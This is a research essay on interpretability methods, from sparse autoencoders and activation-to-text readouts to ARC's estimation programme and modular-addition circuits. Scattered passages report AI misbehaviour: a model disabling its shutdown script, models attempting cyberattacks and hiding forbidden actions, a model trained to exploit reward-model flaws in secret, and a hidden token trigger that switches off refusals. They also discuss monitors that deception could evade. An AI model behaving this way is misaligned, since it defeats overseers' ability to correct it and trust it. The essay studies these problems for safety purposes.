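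A proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find out what it was. In another kind of test, someone forecasts the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behaviour. Nanda's team did something similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The forecast didn't require access to the model's activations.

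Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they openly reason about lying. It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Later that month, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a well-behaved model and one only pretending to behave well may act identically, so tests of behaviour can't easily distinguish them. He compares examining the mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run instead of guessing from what it prints. He also argues that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to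 know when it will stop working.

Gao argues that ambitious interpretability research can get feedback by testing its explanations. One test replaces a feature's activations with values that a person or another model predicts from a written explanation of the feature, and measures how much the network's performance falls. Another applies causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and work up.

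He also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model chooses between two names with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and the explanation left out neurons. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they trained new models to have sparse connections, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model, so the comparison overstates the improvement in explaining ordinary networks.

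One commenter objects that no person can hold all of a large model's detail in mind, and that answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If researchers settle for plausible arguments instead, the commenter sees little difference between their work and pragmatic work. An effective theory would fall between certainty and plausible argument, because it requires knowing only how much the hidden structure could change the answer.

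Another commenter defends Gao's aim by arguing that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, they also reward it for hiding whatever the detector looks for. Understanding the cause might let them fix the problem directly. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected use, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Nanda and colleagues allow research driven by curiosity, but aim to spend no more than about two weeks on it before looking for a task that confirms the finding. That limit suits questions that can be answered quickly, but a theory of how networks represent concepts may take longer to develop.

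*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, adds that the two standards don't coexist in practice. It argues that once a method has to beat simple baselines, only research that passes that test survives, whether or not it led to any understanding. The SAE results make this worry plausible, because a comparison of detectors doesn't measure whether a method led to an unexpected hypothesis. But without such comparisons, Nanda's team might have kept improving a score that nobody could interpret.

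### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team turned away from full reverse-engineering a year after Google DeepMind's team did, and Lindsey gives mainly practical reasons. Models have attempted cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

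The two laboratories still differ over method. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not for guiding the research. His team often starts with a question, such as what a model's assistant persona consists of, and explores until it finds something interesting.

The December 2026 update also mentions new research that describes models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, is one example of a coarser description. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly small changes in one set of values affect another. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text, but some positions make the average noisy. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described an improved version that groups similar activations, fits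 a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Nobody has derived the concepts in such a readout from a network's features or circuits the way physicists derive the coarser Ising chain from the finer one. So for now, researchers can only check whether the levels agree.

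### Translating activations into text

A more ambitious readout produces whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector (the list of a layer's activations at one position in the text) and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to recover the vector from that description alone. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and preliminary training on summaries of texts teaches the verbaliser to write readable prose.

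The training score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The preliminary training typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

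A good score doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also edited descriptions to try to change the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time, though some of the new lines were garbled.

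In other cases, independent evidence supported the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and later found some.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur at several positions in the text are more often true. Deleting true statements harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking whether an individual statement is true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstruction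 score rose, so a better score doesn't mean a given statement is more likely to be true.

Checking a statement about what the model believes is harder still, since nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reveal that Opus 4.6 suspects a test even when it doesn't say so. They sampled 50 positions from each response and flagged the response if any description indicated suspicion. The method flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These rates are useful for comparisons, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

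In a test closer to forecasting unobserved behaviour, an automated investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and had then taught it to exploit these flaws in secret. Investigators using the text readout found this cause even without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. However, the readout didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that investigators found. Part of its success may also come from the verbaliser being a copy of the altered model, with the contents of those documents already in its weights.

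Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser "fundamentally a black box". Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It describes what a model represents at one point, but not the algorithm that produced that representation, and it may be unable to put some information into words. It also takes a lot of compute. Each description uses about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the company's main defence.

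### Opaque predictors and epicycles

A network trained to imitate another could predict the other's answers to new inputs almost perfectly without helping anyone understand either network. Intervention tests don't necessarily rule out such an imitator, since researchers could train it on the results of interventions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that future readout models will predict the results of interventions without anyone running them. If those models succeed, even excellent predictions of those results wouldn't show that a person understands the mechanism.

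A description can also predict well because someone has adjusted it until it fits. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves around a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. Enough circles can reproduce any repeating path as closely as one likes, because each adds a radius, a speed and a starting angle to adjust. A close fit to a planet's past positions is therefore weak evidence that the planet moves on circles. The correction terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs are a more extreme case, because researchers recalculate them for each prompt and can't use them to make predictions for the next.

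A description can add corrections and still be testable. In the series behind Fermi's theory, the mass of the W boson fixes the size of every term in advance, so an extra term adds no new constant to adjust and can turn out to be wrong.

A pragmatist can answer the problem of epicycles by demanding harder predictions. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of Venus fairly well, but it kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look nearly full. In 1610, Galileo saw a nearly full Venus through his telescope. Nobody had adjusted the circles to fit the planet's phases, so the observation was a real test. Unfamiliar inputs and new interventions can test a description of a network in the same way, provided that researchers write down their predictions before they look at the results.

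The opaque imitator is a harder case, because it might pass these tests too. A pragmatist may accept it. If a company needs a warning before its model does something dangerous, a reliable detector that nobody understands is more useful than a clear account that misses half the cases. When people need understanding, for example to decide how to repair a model, pragmatists can set tasks that depend on it, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour. Someone who knows the cause can identify that change directly, whereas someone with only an imitator would have to use it to test many changes.

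This reply is convincing where mistakes are found quickly. It is weaker for behaviour that nobody has observed, because an imitator has been checked only on some kinds of input, and nothing about it shows where its past success stops being a good guide. By contrast, a physicist who has derived Fermi's theory from the Standard Model knows, before testing the theory near 80 GeV, that it will fail there.

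## Bounding the effect of what was left out

Physicists know where Fermi's theory will fail because its series gives the size of every term they omit. A description of a network can be short, pass every intervention test and predict well even if no one knows how much the parts it leaves out could matter. Greenspan and colleagues want to be able to say that changes confined to the omitted detail "cannot change observable X more than ε", where X is whatever the description has to predict and ε is the allowed error. A description that meets this condition has separation of scales.

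The condition has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires that, given the coarse description, the omitted components are very unlikely to move X by more than ε. The stronger form sets a strict limit on how far any change in the omitted detail can move X. Greenspan and colleagues think the weaker form is achievable but would prefer the stronger.

### Independence between scales

Greenspan and colleagues trace separation of scales to a property they call hierarchical conditional independence. It means that, given the coarse variables, the fine detail in one place is almost independent of everything elsewhere.

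The Ising chain has this property exactly. Once the two remaining neighbours of a removed spin are fixed, its probabilities don't depend on the rest of the chain. At K = 1, it is +1 with a probability of 98% if both neighbours are +1, and 50% if they have opposite signs. Removed spins therefore can't combine to produce a large effect that the remaining spins don't already reflect.

In a language model, the coarse variable might be a "scientist" feature and the fine detail might be which scientist the text mentions. If the observable is the refusal rate, the model should refuse requests that mention Einstein as often as requests that mention Turing, provided they activate "scientist" equally. If the rates differ by more than the error budget, the description has to keep the finer features.

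Greenspan and colleagues suggest a more general test, in which the researcher perturbs the omitted directions, such as the tail of a kernel's spectrum, and checks that the observables stay within the budget. The result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses the perturbations. Suppose there are 10,000 omitted directions and only one of them affects the observable. A random perturbation of length 1 typically has a component of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, along that direction, so it moves the observable only 1% as far as a perturbation of the same length along that direction.

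A careful test therefore has to search for damaging perturbations. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for their decomposition, and longer searches found perturbations that did far more damage. Even a long search that finds no damaging perturbation does not establish a bound, since a longer one might find one. A search can also be too severe, because it may find combinations of activations that no real input would produce.

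### One hundred small errors

Suppose a description omits 100 parts of a network, and each part moves the observable up or down by 0.01. If they all move it in the same direction, the total error is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the directions are independent and equally likely, most of the errors cancel. Their variances add, so the total error has variance 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and a typical size of √0.01 = 0.1. In that case, the chance that all 100 parts move the observable in the same direction is about one in 6 × 10²⁹.

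If the parts are independent, the error would usually stay within a budget of 0.2, but knowing only the size of the parts is not enough to prove it. The advantage of independence disappears quickly as the parts become correlated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes 0.01 × (1 + 99ρ).

| Correlation between parts | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
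| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any one pair, yet it more than triples the typical total. The gap between the worst case and the independent case widens with the number of parts. For 10,000 parts of the same size, the worst case is 100, while the typical total is 1 if the parts are independent.

Gross and colleagues faced this problem in their proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers. Researchers usually test an explanation by replacing the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call using these worst-case values pessimal ablation.

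The table of attention scores in these networks is a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with a single pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The networks were almost always right, but the accuracy that could be guaranteed also depended on how the leftover error in another part of the network was bounded. One method guaranteed 63% accuracy, while a cruder one guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

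Gross told Filan that the noise has two sources. Some of it does nothing anywhere in the network, and further training might suppress it. The rest comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, so researchers can't simply remove it. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, which is why a network can store many features with little interference. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.03. But finding the largest overlap requires comparing every pair, and a dictionary of 30 million features, the size Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has about 450 trillion pairs.

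Gross suggests rearranging a network so that its directions follow a system, which would let a short argument cover all the pairs at once. The guarantee would apply to the rearranged network, so developers would have to use that version. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

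### Presuming independence

ARC has been developing such estimates since 2022. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, so the first estimate of the total error from the 100 omitted parts is zero, give or take 0.1. If someone then finds that two parts respond to the same feature, the estimate has to account for their correlation.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the rule with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 480 scores of +1 and 520 of −1, for a total of −40.

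- A sampler assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, and estimates −40/1,000, or −0.04.
- Someone who presumes independence assumes that each unchecked number is as likely to be +1 as −1, and estimates −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004.

If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the second estimate is much closer. That estimate assumes independence, which follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the computation and never assumes that untested cases look like tested ones.

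The method is most promising for rare events. *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center's 2025 account of the programme, describes a hypothetical detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

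But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC replies that conditions don't coincide like this without a structural reason, and that anyone who finds the reason can add it to the estimate. It calls the first claim the no-coincidence principle. Even if the principle is true, an estimate made before anyone has found the reason can be badly wrong, so a heuristic estimate is not a bound.

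### Estimating a network's output from its weights

Averaging the output of N random runs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many related questions about the network.

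The Alignment Research Center expects these explanations to be mathematical objects for an algorithm to use, which may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. If the programme succeeds, it could therefore supply the error estimate that an effective theory needs without giving anyone the understanding that De Regt has in mind.

By late 2025, ARC had a method that matched sampling for some problems about random geometry and a proof sketch for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published the full result for random networks in May. (An MLP is a plain layered network.) Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate summary statistics for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. A network with three neurons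 shows the basic step:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another receives 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both totals also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent.
2. The neurons replace negative totals with zero. This changes the mean to 0.399 and the variance to 0.341.
3. A third neuron subtracts the second value from the first, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682, and again replaces negative totals with zero. If its total followed a bell curve, its average output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or 0.329.

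The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. With 100 neurons in the first layer, half of them added and half subtracted, the estimate would be about 0.1% too high, because a sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues reduce the remaining error by tracking further statistics called cumulants, which measure correlations and departures from a bell curve. If K is the highest order of cumulant they track and n is the width of the network, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

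This is close to what physicists want from an effective theory, because each additional order should reduce the error by a known factor. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most about (L/n)^K, times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers. The same ratio of depth to width controls the corrections in Roberts and Yaida's theory, which averages over random weights. Wu and colleagues instead start from one network's actual weights and average over its inputs.

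For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method was often slower than sampling in elapsed time because the code hadn't been optimised.

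The method is still weak on deep networks. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on it, and the first round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, the third-order method was 46 times as good as sampling at a depth of 4 but only 1.3 times as good at a depth of 32. The best published entries used forms of sampling, but the top teams had published nothing.

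The second round, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks where the method had worked well. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, who was in about tenth place, reported using a third-order version of the method. This fits the conjecture that the ratio matters more than depth alone, though one entry is weak evidence.

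### Rare outputs and trained networks

Sampling is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples. If the true probability is 1/(100N), most sets of N samples contain no events and give an estimate of zero, while the few that contain one give an estimate 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error is about ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate.

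*Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier research on rare outputs, reported that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling. Wu and colleagues tested their newer method on random networks by estimating how often an output neuron's total exceeds a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, a hundred times below what that many samples can detect. It outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities about a hundred times smaller than that.

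None of this yet extends to ordinary trained networks. In a random network, low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make a particular high-order correlation important, and a method that drops everything above third order will miss it. ARC proposes supplying "advice" that picks out the correlations to track, and updating it at every step of training. Its researchers describe random networks as the base case of a proof by induction, and training as the much harder inductive step.

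In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) says the programme depends on two bets. He considers it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation takes little more effort than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, but he points out that nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

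### What sparse autoencoders leave out

For large language models, the omitted detail that researchers have measured most often is the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. An SAE that captures 93% of the variance, like the GPT-2 example in Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey's work on compression, still leaves an error about 26% as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean, because the missing 7% is a share of squared distance and √0.07 is about 0.26.

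One way to measure the consequences is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with an SAE of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The loss rose to the level they would expect from a model with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Whether this error is large depends on the unit. If the loss follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, cutting compute to a tenth raises the part of the loss above its floor by only 12%. More recent methods, such as Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition and Anthropic's replacement models, also do not fully match the models they replace.

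The SAE's error doesn't seem to behave like independent noise, so its size matters more. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the SAE's error in GPT-2 with random changes of the same length and found that the error moved the model's output probabilities between 2 and 4.5 times as far. Later that year, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly.

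An error that researchers can predict from the activations has structure, so the calculation that combined 100 errors of 0.01 into a total of 0.1 may be far too optimistic for an SAE. The structure might also be useful, because researchers can try to add the predictable part of the error to the description. The remaining error could still matter on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for Smith and colleagues' probes.

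### Averages and worst cases

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and the history of their field supports this preference. Classical learning theory produced complete guarantees for simple learning systems, but neural networks later performed much better than those guarantees could explain. Predictions of average behaviour can be informative without any guarantee, whereas a correct bound can be almost uninformative, as Gross and colleagues' guarantee for 57 inputs was. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks, and they accept this to keep the account simple.

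That choice makes sense for an engineer predicting the loss of the next training run. Nobody has chosen the training text to make the prediction fail, so unusual passages have little effect on the total. The choice is harder to defend if someone is looking for inputs on which the description fails.

Adversarial inputs show how small differences that a description ignores can add up to a large effect. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a classifier multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 before adding them up. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in an independently random direction typically moves the score by √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. In the worst case, an attacker who knows the weights matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, along with a photograph of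 a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after a change too small to see. A description that ignores small differences between pixels may therefore be excellent for ordinary photographs but useless for adversarial ones.

Hidden triggers can be even harder to find. Suppose a particular sequence of five tokens switches off a model's refusals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five random tokens match the sequence about once in 3 × 10²³ tries. The trigger has no measurable effect on the average refusal rate, so a theory that predicts only the average can leave it out and still be accurate to many decimal places. But an attacker who knows the sequence can use it to switch off refusals of dangerous requests.

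ARC's plan for using its estimates falls between the two standards because it estimates an average, but over inputs chosen because they are dangerous. One process would search for a distribution of inputs on which the model is most likely to cause a catastrophe, and another would train the model to make catastrophes less likely on that distribution. Sampling would be too slow once catastrophes became rare, so ARC needs an estimate that doesn't depend on observing one. Training the model to lower this estimate may do so by finding weights for which the presumption of independence fails.

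No method that starts from the finished weights can rule this out in every case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. The same would apply to a network's weights. ARC therefore wants to record a network's structure as it forms during training, before anything can hide it. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimates for trained or deliberately sabotaged networks will require a record of how the weights came about. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model would not have that record.

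## Testing whether the description carries over to other networks

An error bound calculated from one network's weights covers only that network. Retraining a model from a new random start changes almost every weight, so the old description may no longer fit. Physicists can reuse an effective theory because of universality, but only experiments can show whether anything similar holds for networks. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks that do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock), which are small enough to train by the hundred and analyze in detail.

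### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. This is modular addition, and the clock can have any number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums on a 113-hour clock and worked out how it answers the rest. On a 12-hour clock, the same method adds 10 and 3 as follows:

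1. Place each number on a circle. The angle is 300° for 10 and 90° for 3. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3.
2. Apply the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to an angle of 30°, the position of 1.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and 30°. The answer 1 scores 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87.

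On a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network avoids this by adding up scores from several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each hour moves the hand k times as far. At frequency 5 on a 12-hour clock, each hour moves the hand 150°, so 12 and 2 are far from 1.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
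|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both circles, the right answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

The 113-hour network used five frequencies, and cosine waves at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

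Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks that differed only in their random start. All of them used the same method, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Second | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Third | 40, 44, 53 |
| Fourth | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Fifth | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

A description that names frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 therefore fits one network, while one that leaves the frequencies to be measured fits all five, much as one formula covers every uniform Ising chain once a physicist has measured the coupling. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why the frequencies vary. In two-layer networks, each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies that compete during training. The winner depends on how strong each frequency happened to be at the start and how well its waves lined up.

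The method also appeared in networks trained on other clock sizes and amounts of data. One exception was a group trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. This group's representations of numbers were not concentrated in a few frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this, but an ordinary neuron cannot multiply its inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore compared ordinary transformers with versions in which they held attention constant, all doing addition on a 59-hour clock. The ordinary version they examined in detail used the method above, which they call the clock. The constant-attention version used a different method, which they call the pizza.

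The pizza method takes the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. This is half of the 30° that marks the answer, so the network only has to double the angle. It can approximate this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons.

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its distance from the centre multiplies every score. For 10 + 3 this distance is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the two points are close together and the right answer scores 0.97. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output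 scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

They also varied the strength of attention continuously between the two versions. Networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to use both methods. Changing a setting can therefore change the mechanism without affecting accuracy.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have been close to circular. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) claims more than these experiments show when it cites them as part of its support for calling circles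 "a robust empirical regularity".

Yip and colleagues, whose proofs treat the middle layer as approximating an integral, worked out how pizza networks double the angle. Let s be the direction of the midpoint. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ and is active when s is within 90° of it. The neuron then adds to the scores of answers whose angle θ is near 2φ. If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the neurons' contributions to an answer approximate

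∫ max(0, cos(s − φ)) × cos(θ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − 2s)

with φ running over a full turn. The right-hand side is largest when θ is 2s, as the pizza method requires. In the network they studied most closely, the sum over actual neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%, although the error they could prove without trying every input was 48–70%.

The analysis was repeated on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. When each frequency in those 100 networks was examined separately, the error was below 10% in 82% of cases. The integral is therefore a good description of most of these networks, but anyone studying a new network still has to check that it applies.

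Their results also make the distinction between pizza and clock less sharp. The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, this happens with both 10 and 4, which sum to 2, and 9 and 3, which sum to 12. But most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency moves both 10 and 4 to 240°, so their midpoint is on the rim, where the signal is strongest. With this correction included, the clock formula fitted the pizza network's overall scores better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86.

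### A description that covers both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a sum on a large clock into sums on smaller ones. For example, 10 and 3 can be added on a 12-hour clock using their remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Divided by 3, they leave 1 and 0, so their sum leaves 1. Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their sum again leaves 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer.

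The numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and mathematicians call such a set a coset. A 59-hour clock has no cosets of this kind because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and with enough frequencies the right answer is the only number in all the sets.

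The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. The paper's theorem shows that five randomly chosen frequencies on a 59-hour clock, or nine on a 5,900-hour clock, are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the clock size.

The evidence covers transformers with both kinds of attention and plain layered networks, each with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. The researchers could usually replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy. But a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers uses every available frequency, which means 29 on a 59-hour clock. Adding a layer or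 a trainable representation reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Much of the same team extended this work in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and grouped the neurons by frequency. In the groups they plotted from each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza method predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. A plain network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, produced a torus instead.

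The outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two networks still differ, since the right answer's score depended much more on the distance between a and b in the pizza network than in the clock network. Yip and colleagues' finding suggests that both observations could be true, because a network might compute midpoints first and then correct for their distance from the centre well enough that its outputs look like a clock network's.

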